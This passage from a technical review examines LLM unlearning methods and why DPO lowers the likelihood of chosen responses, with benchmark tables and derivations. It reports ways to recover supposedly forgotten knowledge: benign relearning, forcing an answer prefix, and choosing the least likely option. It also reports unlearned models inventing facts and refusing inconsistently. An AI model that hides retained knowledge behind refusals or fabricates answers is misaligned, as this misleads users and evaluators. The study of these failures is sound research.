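| Before unlearning | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| GradDiff | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| BS-T | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| BS-S | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

BS-S had the best combined score for every model size and forget-set size tested, leading NPO by 0.01 to 0.07. But these scores don't detect spurious unlearning. NPO's forgetting score on the 1B model already equals the retrained model's, yet NPO produced "She mainly writes in English" in that same setting. A higher score therefore can't show that BS-S fixes the problem.

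WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge where guessing scores 0.25. On Zephyr 7B, BS-S lowered accuracy from 0.64 to 0.26 in biology and from 0.45 to 0.27 in cybersecurity, while MMLU accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.54. NPO scored 0.27 and 0.30, with MMLU at 0.44. RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random direction, scored 0.29 and 0.27, with MMLU at 0.55. BS-S clearly improves on NPO, but hardly on RMU.

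### Whether the knowledge is gone

The example answers show more about where the mass went. These come from Llama 3.2 1B:

| Method | Language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in | Title of another book by Xin Lee Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | English | The Village That Vanished |
| GradDiff | English | The Village That Crumbled |
| NPO | English | The Village That Vanished |
| WGA | English, with some works translated into Chinese | The Village That Withered |
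| BS-T | "the Taiwanese dialect" | The City That Lights Out |
| BS-S | "her commonplace language", then broken text | The Streetpiece That Split |

GradDiff and WGA changed one word of the title. BS-T and BS-S produced answers further from the original, with invented facts and partly broken English. But when the researchers asked whether Aysha Al-Hashim's books exist in languages other than English, models trained with either method still gave the correct answer, that they are available in many languages. Li and colleagues count these answers as successes because they no longer list the languages.

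Suppressing confident answers has no obvious end point. BS-S doesn't check whether a sampled response contains the forgotten fact, so if the model began to answer "I don't know" with confidence, resampling would lead to that answer being suppressed too. This may be one reason some BS-S answers read so badly.

Li and colleagues also used a language model to judge the methods, and they present the higher similarity ratings of BS-T and BS-S as an improvement. But under the judge's instructions, a rating of 5 means an answer is identical in meaning to the forgotten one, and it also counts as a success. Unless the researchers reversed the scale, the higher ratings mean the BS-T and BS-S answers stayed closer to the forgotten text.

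A model that gives a completely different answer may still have the original information in its weights. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model's internal representations still leak what it supposedly forgot. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent, NPO and a third method to make a Llama-2-7B model forget the full names of some TOFU authors. They then fine-tuned it on questions about the full names of *other* authors. The forgotten names came back, although the new data didn't contain them. Fine-tuning on other facts about the forgotten authors, in text that did contain their names, recovered less. The model must have kept the names in some form, and fine-tuning on the same kind of question was enough to make them likely again.

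### Invented facts and unreliable refusals

Gu and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should be honest, which they define as admitting ignorance of the forgotten material and continuing to do so when asked again. By this definition, a model is dishonest if it invents a substitute answer, or if it refuses once and then answers.

Researchers tested nine methods on WMDP's hazardous biology questions, and all of them fell short. RMU made models forget effectively and preserved their general knowledge, but those models declined only 1.4 percent of open-ended questions, compared with 1.9 percent before unlearning. When the researchers asked about the painkiller Vioxx, the RMU model made up a description of it.

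Training a model to reply "I don't know" produces far more refusals, but these can hide knowledge the model still has. Models trained with one such method, IDK+AP, often refused open-ended questions but still scored well on the multiple-choice version. Gu and colleagues applied refusal training to a model that had already unlearned the material through RMU. It refused 63 percent of the questions at first, but when they asked again, the share it had refused both times was only 26 percent.

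When gradient-ascent models chose "I don't know" in multiple-choice tests, the choice came from a bias toward one position in the list. The models chose that position about as often when researchers replaced that answer with a remark about the weather in California. The entropy of their first-token distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread, had also dropped sharply. A few tokens, some of them rare or irrelevant, held most of the mass.

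In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer "I don't know" to questions about TOFU authors. When they forced each answer to begin with "The answer is:", much of the forgotten information reappeared. If we picture responses as a tree, refusal training moves probability mass between branches at the first word, but it doesn't have to change the probabilities further along the branch that starts with "The answer is:".

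To make refusals more stable, Gu and colleagues propose ReVa. They compute the average direction of an RMU model's activations on 20 prompts it refuses, then train the model so that its activations on forget text point in that direction. Applied after RMU, ReVa produced refusals on 61 percent of questions and repeated refusals on 45 percent. Combined with BLUR, another unlearning method, the figures were 64 and 63 percent. The improvement didn't extend to multiple choice, where the models chose "I don't know" in fewer than 10 percent of cases. All of these tests used WMDP, and none measured whether further fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

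### Stopping early or naming a destination

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) criticizes the usual forget losses for specifying only what should become less likely. Its method, MASC, doesn't specify a replacement either, but it stops before one answer dominates. At each position, MASC compares the forgotten token with the $k$ most likely alternatives. It stops lowering the forgotten token's probability once that token's share of the total for all these tokens is at most a threshold $\rho$, and training ends once enough tokens meet this condition.

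In the five-step softmax example, a threshold of one half would stop training after the second step, when the suppressed token has probability 0.438 and the runner-up 0.409. If training continues, the runner-up reaches 0.90. The researchers also prove a bound on exact reproduction. If the condition holds for a fraction $1-\alpha$ of a text's $T$ tokens, the text's probability is at most $\rho^{\lceil(1-\alpha)T\rceil}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 tokens, that is about 4 in a million. The bound covers only the exact wording, so a paraphrase can remain likely.

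**Flattening the top tokens.** Zhai and colleagues specify a destination for the mass, namely an even split among the leading candidates. Their method, PALU, takes the $K$ most likely tokens under the reference model and pulls their logits towards a common value $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top-}K}(z_i - c)^2.$$

This loss acts on logits rather than log-probabilities, so it has no term that raises a token's logit in proportion to its probability. With free logits, the tokens outside the top $K$ keep their relative probabilities, as in the first toy table, where only one logit changed. The loss also has a minimum, which it reaches when all $K$ logits equal $c$.

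The forgotten token becomes one of $K$ equally likely tokens. If $K$ were 10, the model could still produce it up to one time in ten. A lower $c$ reduces that chance by moving probability to the rest of the vocabulary, but it doesn't determine which tokens there receive it. PALU also trains only on the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase, on the theory that a wrong start keeps the model from completing the phrase. A prompt that supplies the right start might therefore still recover the rest.

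In tests of forgetting 5 percent of TOFU with Llama-2-7B, PALU reached a forget quality of 0.71 and a utility of 0.62, compared with 0.63 and 0.59 for NPO. PDU, an earlier method that spreads probability over the entire vocabulary, had a fluency of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for PALU and 0.89 for a retrained model. With Llama 3.1 8B, PDU's fluency was 0.81, so spreading probability this widely doesn't always damage the text as much.

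**Training on alternative answers.** *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) prompts the model to write plausible false answers to each forget question. It then runs DPO with the false answers as chosen responses and the true answer as rejected, plus a retain term. On the 10 percent forget set, a judge found 86 percent of the resulting answers sensible and consistent with the question, compared with 65 percent when the same method used "I don't know" as the chosen response. NPO scored 20 percent in one comparison and 52 percent in another.

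Their ablations show that training on the alternatives isn't enough. Without also pushing down the true answer, it left forget quality below $10^{-11}$. This is likely because the updates that raise an alternative's probability shrink once it has most of the mass. The true answer is then improbable but can still be much more probable than the other false answers, and forget quality depends on that comparison.

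Forget quality also depended on the number of alternatives per question. It was 0.06 with one, barely above the threshold for success, then rose to 0.74 with five and fell to 0.25 with ten. Mekala and colleagues prefer several because a single alternative teaches the model to state one falsehood confidently.

**Partial model collapse.** Scholten and colleagues avoid negative gradients altogether. Their method, PMC, samples $n$ responses $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to a forget question from the current model, picks one, and fine-tunes the model on it while also training on retained data. It picks response $x_i$ with probability

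$$\frac{e^{r(x_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r(x_j)/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly it favours high rewards. The reward $r$ is one minus the response's word overlap with the original model's answer. Repeating this shifts the distribution towards responses that share no words with the old answer.

To see why PMC works, suppose it always picked the better of two samples, and 1 percent of the model's responses had the highest reward. If training copied the selected distribution exactly, that share would be 2 percent after one round and over 99 percent after nine. If the share started at zero, it would stay there, so the researchers' proof of convergence requires some initial mass on the best responses. Two responses with equal reward would keep their original ratio, as in proportional sharing, although sampling errors can change that ratio in practice.

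The reward doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, and Scholten and colleagues found that the answers mostly became invented facts, gibberish or general refusals such as "There is no public information". They tried 100 configurations of each method on TOFU, and PMC gave the best trade-offs between forgetting and utility on all three models tested. The comparison favours PMC somewhat, because the forgetting score uses the same kind of word overlap that PMC trains against. A short paraphrase can also receive a high reward. With an overlap of 0.20, "She mainly writes in English" would receive 0.8 out of 1.

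The same experiments showed that pushing the true answer down too far can reveal it. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions with reworded true answers. When NPO had made one option extremely unlikely, that option was often the true answer, so an attacker could recover it by choosing the least likely option. PMC didn't show this pattern. The finding is compatible with Li and colleagues' paraphrases, because NPO can move mass to a few rewordings of a fact while pushing other rewordings below the false answers.

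### The retrained model as a standard

A model retrained without the forget set also usually guesses when a user asks about a forgotten author. Mekala and colleagues measured the average probability that models gave to their own answers on TOFU's forget questions. It was 0.99 before unlearning and 0.89 for the retrained model, so the retrained model guessed with confidence. Their own method with five alternatives gave 0.78, which is arguably safer but less like the retrained model.

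*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", argues that an unlearned model should be judged by whether it behaves like the retrained model under the same conditions. It treats guessing as an expected result of removing evidence. If the forgotten fact also appears in the remaining data, both models should still be able to state it. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts false answers, because the retrained model gives them too.

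By this standard, a model can forget too much. On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, a benchmark of copyrighted text, a retrained model still scored 0.14 for overlap with the original wording and 0.30 for overlap with correct answers about the books. BS-S reduced both scores to zero, which Li and colleagues call complete forgetting. It also lowered the score on retained knowledge to 0.39, compared with 0.69 for the retrained model.

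The standard is hard to apply, though, partly because retraining is expensive. Scholten and colleagues also point out that training is partly random, so two retrained models can differ substantially and a comparison with one of them proves little. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed three families of mostly gradient-based methods and found that none produces a model equivalent to a retrained one.

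Gu and colleagues reject guessing for a different reason. They argue that a user who is given an invented fact is worse off than one who is told the model doesn't know. This objection is strongest for medical questions such as the one about Vioxx. It is easy to overlook on TOFU because the authors in it are fictitious and a false answer harms nobody.

The retrained model shows what should remain after the influence of some data is gone, while honesty concerns what a deployed model should tell its users. A developer could pursue both by first removing the information and then training the model to admit ignorance, as ReVa does. The model should then refuse every question it doesn't know the answer to. If it refused only questions about deleted people and guessed about others it knew nothing about, its refusals would reveal who had asked for deletion.

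## Why preference training can make both responses less likely

Unlearning supplies only text to suppress. Preference training also supplies a response to make more likely, yet DPO often lowers the probability of both.

The DPO loss can fall even when both responses become less likely, because it depends only on the margin $m_w - m_l$ between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios to the reference model. This margin grows whenever the rejected response falls further than the chosen one. The table shows the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ for the average changes that Mouiche and Bahi measured on Pythia-410M, treated as if they came from a single pair. Gradient gating, one of the remedies below, modifies DPO.

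| Model | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | 0.212 |
| After DPO with gradient gating | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | 0.356 |

DPO reached a lower loss than gating, even though DPO made the chosen response about 150,000 times less likely and gating made it about three times more likely.

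### How the two gradients interact

A loss that permits a joint fall doesn't have to cause one. Whether it happens depends on $g_w$ and $g_l$, the gradients of the two log-probabilities. As before, one small step changes the chosen log-probability by about $c\,(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l)$. It changes the rejected one by about $c\,(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2)$. The margin changes by the difference, $c\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. Both responses fall when

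$$\|g_w\|^2 < g_w \cdot g_l < \|g_l\|^2.$$

Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 3 and their inner product is 1.5. The log-probability of the chosen response then falls by $0.5c$, that of the rejected response falls by $7.5c$, and the margin between them grows by $7c$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, who showed the effect in a small model using sentiment labels, call this coupling "gradient entanglement".

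The inner product of two gradients can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the chosen response can become less likely only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. This is common with off-policy data, because responses from another model contain many tokens that the trained model finds unlikely, and the gradient on a token's own logit is largest for unlikely tokens.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, measured these quantities for Llama 3 8B on the test pairs of UltraFeedback. The inner product was positive for 71.4 percent of pairs, which they attribute to similar wording in the two responses. In one pair, the chosen response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler." For 81.7 percent of pairs, the inner product was smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$, so a step on one of those pairs alone would lower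 the rejected response's probability. For most of the other pairs, such a step would *raise* it. The researchers don't report the share of pairs whose inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall.

Pal and colleagues, who proposed a remedy called DPO-Positive, had earlier linked the fall in likelihood to pairs of responses with a small edit distance. Such pairs can be a problem because of entanglement, since near-identical texts share most of their gradient. But when Razin and colleagues tested edit distance on ordinary preference data, it predicted the falls poorly.

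Yang and colleagues, crediting Tajwar and colleagues, also mention limited model capacity as an explanation. A model with too little capacity might be unable to separate two similar responses without lowering the probability of both. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues saw temporary falls in probability when they trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single pair of one-word answers. Model size is also a poor predictor of the damage, which differed widely between Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B on the same data.

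### What happens after the responses diverge

If two responses begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel in the margin. After the responses diverge, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response's remaining tokens in contexts where it doesn't raise the probability of any chosen token. This can make the chosen response less likely only through shared weights, which spread the squeezing effect to similar contexts in that response.

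Suppose the model predicts the four-token distribution from the earlier worked example, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, at one position in the chosen response and one in the rejected response. The next token is the 0.20 one in the chosen response and the 0.01 one in the rejected response. The direct update on the chosen token raises its log-probability by $1.138\eta$. Suppressing the rejected token lowers the chosen token's log-probability by $0.328\kappa\eta$, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly an update at one position carries over to the other.

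Even with $\kappa = 1$, one rejected position can't outweigh the direct push, but four can. With $\kappa = 0.1$, 35 positions can. Responses often have hundreds of tokens, so many weak effects can plausibly add up to lower the chosen token's probability. The estimate leaves out the other positions in the chosen response, which also affect this probability and could raise or lower it.

### A reference model that has learned the chosen responses

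Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the chosen responses *should* become less likely under the usual recipe. Their argument starts from an identity that holds for any trained model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The KL divergence on the right is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So if training changes the model at all, the reference model's own responses must lose log-probability on average. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before preference training. If it has learned their distribution, the chosen responses are typical samples from that model, and their average log-ratio must fall.

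For example, suppose annotators choose answer A to a prompt 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent of the time, and the reference model matches these rates. If DPO moves the model to 90 and 10 percent, the average log-ratio of the chosen answers is

$$0.6 \log\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx -0.31.$$

Answer A has gained probability, but the average has still fallen.

The argument depends on how well the reference model fits the chosen responses. If $q$ is their true distribution, the same algebra gives

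$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[m_w] = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

If fine-tuning fits $q$ perfectly, the first term is zero and the average can only fall. Otherwise, the chosen responses can become more likely as long as preference training brings the model closer to $q$. A short round of fine-tuning usually leaves the fit imperfect, which may be why the chosen responses became more likely when LLaMA-7B was trained on UltraFeedback.

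Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea with Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned the model before DPO, the log-ratios of both responses declined while the margin between them grew. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the average log-ratio showed little trend, and the log-ratio of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

This result supports the argument, but it also fits the squeezing account, since Ren and Sutherland saw likelihoods fall faster after longer fine-tuning. Likelihoods can also fall without fine-tuning, as Razin and colleagues saw temporarily. The identity is best understood as a constraint on averages. It explains why a fall is normal for a well-fitted reference model, but it doesn't determine how large the fall is or which responses become more likely.

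### Whether the mass disperses over unseen responses

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) describe three tendencies of DPO. The rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability spreads to responses that appear in no training pair.

They derive the first two from the gradient of the loss with respect to each response's probability:

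$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi(y_l)} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}.$$

If the chosen response has probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001, the derivative for the rejected response is 500 times larger than the derivative for the chosen one. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit and the chosen response's derivative approaches zero. *Rethinking DPO* uses the same kind of derivative to argue that the rejected response dominates training.

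The imbalance comes from the choice of units. A network's parameters act on logits, and the relevant derivative there is the one with respect to log-probability. Multiplying each derivative by its own probability gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \log \pi(y_w)} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(m_w - m_l)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \log \pi(y_l)} = +\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(m_w - m_l)\big).$$

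The two pushes are equal and opposite at every stage, and they weaken together as the margin grows. Yan and colleagues show in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens have the same scale, which is compatible with this result, but they maintain that the imbalance still matters for whole sequences.

The chosen and rejected responses are asymmetric because a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. Once the chosen response is likely, nearly all further growth in the margin between them has to come from making the rejected response less likely.

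To test the third tendency, Yan and colleagues built a toy model with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. A three-layer network takes a prompt and assigns a probability to each response. Four responses are chosen, each the best answer to one prompt, another four are rejected, and the last two appear in no pair. The researchers started the chosen and rejected responses at 0.12 each, to imitate on-policy data, and ran DPO for 500 epochs. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first, with the best answer peaking at about 0.6, and later declined, while the two unseen responses gained slightly.

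They then imitated off-policy data by starting the chosen responses, the rejected responses or both at 0.02. The three tendencies were stronger in these runs. But the lower starting values also changed which responses were the favourites:

| Chosen responses start at | Rejected responses start at | Left for each unseen response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
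| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

In all three off-policy runs, the unseen responses began as the most likely ones. Squeezing and dispersal would therefore both send mass to them, so the toy model can't distinguish the two. Because it has only two unseen responses, it also can't show whether mass spreads widely among unseen responses or collects on a few.

The two accounts are compatible if "unseen" means "absent from the training pairs". When both responses in a pair come from sources other than the model, the model's most likely response is usually not in the pair, so squeezing that moves mass to it also moves mass to an unseen response. The two accounts can also hold at different times, since mass can spread out first and concentrate later, as in the five-step softmax example.

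They conflict if dispersal means that unseen responses in general become more likely, or that the mass scatters "randomly", as Yan and colleagues put it. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, DPO lowered the probability of every type of unseen response they tracked, so the mass must have gone to a small part of the unseen set.

### Rewarding the chosen response directly

The most direct remedy adds the ordinary training loss on the chosen response:

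$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The upward push on the chosen response then has the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(m_w - m_l)) + \alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and the added term contributes 1, which is 20 times as much. The added term's share then grows as the DPO part shrinks. A small $\alpha$ leaves DPO's behaviour nearly unchanged, so $\alpha$ is hard to choose.

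DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[m_w - m_l - \lambda \max(0, -m_w)\big]\Big).$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the DPO run in the first table would have an adjusted margin of $14.45 - 59.5 = -45.05$, so its loss would be very high. But the penalty vanishes once the chosen response is back at its reference probability. The model can then keep lowering the loss by making the rejected response less likely, and the probability mass this frees can go to any other response.

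*Rethinking DPO* shows this in a toy task with four responses per prompt, two of which are not in any preference pair. DPO-Positive stopped the chosen responses from becoming less likely but barely raised the probability of one of them, and some unseen responses became more likely. The version with the ordinary training loss worked better in this task.

### Bounding the penalty on the rejected response

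Bounded DPO (BDPO), the method that *Rethinking DPO* proposes, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

The mixture can't drop below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, however far the rejected response's probability falls. With the recommended $\lambda = 0.5$, suppressing the rejected response can add at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats to the margin. Any further increase in the margin has to come from the chosen response.

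The same bound also limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. The adjusted margin starts at zero and can't become negative if training on a single pair lowers the loss at every step. The chosen log-ratio therefore stays above $\log(1-\lambda)$, so the chosen response keeps at least half of its starting probability when $\lambda = 0.5$. The guarantee covers one pair per prompt and doesn't account for interference from other prompts.

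BDPO also weakens the push on the rejected response very quickly. If $r$ is that response's probability relative to the reference model, the push has the weight

$$\frac{\lambda r}{\lambda r + 1 - \lambda}$$

compared with the push on the chosen response. For $\lambda = 0.5$ this equals $r/(1+r)$, which is half the NPO weight with $\beta = 1$. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 after a fall of one nat and 0.007 after a fall of five. Spread over a 200-token response, five nats is only 0.025 nats per token. For long responses, BDPO therefore soon becomes training on the chosen response alone, with a strength that fades as the margin grows.

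The researchers trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1 percent of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs and tracked the logarithm of the pair's total probability, $\log(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x))$. It declined steadily under DPO and stayed high under BDPO. A decline means that probability mass left the pair. But a sum of two very small probabilities mostly reflects the larger one, so once the rejected response's probability has fallen, the measure adds little information beyond the chosen response's log-probability.

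In the same run, adding the ordinary training loss pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards one and moved the model far from the reference. DPO-Positive and BDPO also made the chosen responses more likely, but kept the model much closer to the reference.

The differences in benchmark scores are small. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems.

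| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with added likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO leads in every column, but the researchers ran each configuration only once. With 541 prompts, each IFEval score has a standard error of roughly 1.9 points, which is about the size of BDPO's lead over DPO.

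### Scaling down the rejected term

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a coefficient $f$ slightly below one, so the margin becomes $m_w - f m_l$. If both log-ratios fall by $t$, the ordinary DPO margin stays the same, but the shifted margin shrinks by $(1-f)t$, which discourages joint falls. With $f = 0.95$, a joint fall of 20 nats reduces the shifted margin by one nat.

When $f$ is above one, making both responses less likely together would improve the loss. Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$ on Llama 3 8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text. Standard DPO uses $f = 1$, which is the boundary between this case and $f$ below one.

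The coefficient also tends to reduce the margin relative to DPO. Compared with a DPO step, a DPO-Shift step changes the chosen log-probability by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\,g_w \cdot g_l$, which is positive for most pairs. It changes the margin by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2)$, which is negative for most pairs. In the experiments, smaller values of $f$ made chosen responses more likely but lowered the share of test pairs with a positive margin. At $f = 0.99$, chosen responses still became noticeably more likely, and that share hardly changed.

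The gain in likelihood can be large without much effect on quality. With $f = 0.95$, perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO, so the typical probability of a token in those responses was 0.22 instead of 0.05. But on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of ten, the same setting scored 6.44 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 6.51 for DPO, and tied with DPO at 6.88 with Qwen 2 7B. Of the 16 fixed and gradually changing coefficients, 7 beat DPO on Llama and 3 did on Qwen.

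Yan and colleagues had proposed an equivalent change, called Flex-DPO, with separate constants $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ for the two responses. Their setting of 0.1 and 0.08 corresponds to $f = 0.8$. It raised the share of fully correct answers on a mathematics test from 29.9 to 30.1 percent, too small a difference to count as evidence.

Mouiche and Bahi make the coefficient depend on the rejected response. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies $m_l$ by

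$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - \tau)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. With their defaults $\alpha = 50$ and $\tau = 0.10$, the gate is 0.99 at $s = 0.20$, falls to 0.08 at $s = 0.05$ and approaches 0.007 as $s$ approaches zero. DPO therefore works almost normally on plausible rejected responses and nearly stops pushing on implausible ones.

One comparison on Pythia-410M covers several losses. IPO trains towards a fixed margin, and Cal-DPO adds terms that pull each log-ratio towards its own target.

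| Method | Change in margin | Change in chosen | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Part of the improvement may come from stopping at a smaller margin. IPO and Gate-DPO are the most informative comparison because they reached the same margin. Gate-DPO did much less damage to unrelated responses, so its advantage over IPO doesn't come from a smaller margin. Cal-DPO did almost as well without a gate, which suggests that limiting how far the rejected response falls matters more than the mechanism used to do it.

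DPO-Shift helped little here, although it had a large effect on perplexity in the larger models. The size of Gate-DPO's benefit is uncertain. In separate runs with the same model and training budget, the change for the chosen response was −4.84 under DPO and +3.50 under Gate-DPO.

Gated models gave better answers than their ungated counterparts in 52 to 69 percent of cases. Each comparison used only 30 prompts, and the small models, both gated and ungated, often repeated themselves, with one DPO model describing the sea as "flat" more than 50 times in a row.

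### Changing the optimizer

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes how the gradient is computed and keeps the same loss and data. Sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss changes slowly nearby. Doing this for the whole network nearly doubles the training time, so the paper's version moves only the output layer, which adds 2 to 3 percent.

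Their theory describes squeezing in terms of curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the logits move. With fixed hidden states, a negative update widens the gap between the model's probabilities and the target. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, it multiplies the gap by about $1 + a\lambda$, where $a$ grows with the step size, so the gap grows fastest where curvature is high. The sharpness-aware step changes the factor to about $1 + a(\lambda - \tilde\rho\lambda^2)$, with $\tilde\rho$ proportional to $\rho$, which slows the growth most in high-curvature directions.

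On Pythia-2.8B, the method made chosen responses more likely, made the probability of rejected ones fall more slowly, and stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability. In dialogue, it beat the dataset's chosen responses 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 56.4 percent for DPO. With Mistral-7B, the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 19.0 to 23.1.

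It is less clear that curvature explains these gains. Moving the output layer by $\rho$ changes the logits by at most $\rho$ times the length of the hidden state. At the best setting for Pythia, $\rho = 10^{-4}$, the logits would change by at most 0.01 for a hidden state of length 100, so the correction at each step should be small.

### Training on the model's own responses

Another option is to change the data by replacing off-policy pairs with on-policy ones. Yan and colleagues tested this on Baichuan2-33B with mathematics problems. For on-policy pairs, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For off-policy pairs, the chosen response was the dataset's solution and the rejected one came from a weaker Qwen model. The table gives the changes in average log-probability per token and the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, which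 was 44.5 percent before DPO.

| Source of chosen | Source of rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model | Own model | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Own model | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Own model | Weaker model | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Weaker model | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

Fully on-policy pairs gave the best results and were the only pairs whose chosen responses became less likely. Baichuan2-13B showed the same pattern, with its rate of full marks rising from 32.2 to 37.1 percent, although its "on-policy" pairs came from the 33B model. The researchers attribute the better results to a slower fall in the likelihood of rejected responses. Another possible reason is that two solutions by the same model differ mainly in their reasoning, while solutions from different sources also differ in style, which gives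 DPO an easier way to widen the margin.

A small fall in the chosen response is what the KL identity would lead one to expect here. If both responses are random samples from the reference model, their log-ratios satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,[m_w + m_l] = -2\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big),$$

so the chosen responses can gain on average only if the rejected ones lose more. Picking the best and worst of eight samples loosens this constraint without removing the tendency. The mass that leaves a sampled solution can go to other correct solutions that the model might have written, in which case a lower probability for the chosen one does no harm.

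## When the mass lands on harmful answers

A dangerous request has fewer good alternative answers than a mathematics problem, because most acceptable answers are refusals and most other fluent answers comply. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse such requests, but both began to comply more often.

### Training a model to refuse

The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 unsafe prompts. The models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most of them. After removing 15 prompts that lacked human-labelled responses, the researchers put 85 percent of the rest, about 370 prompts, into a training set. They then built one preference pair per prompt:

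1. The model wrote two responses.
2. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal.
3. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model called PairRM picked the chosen response.

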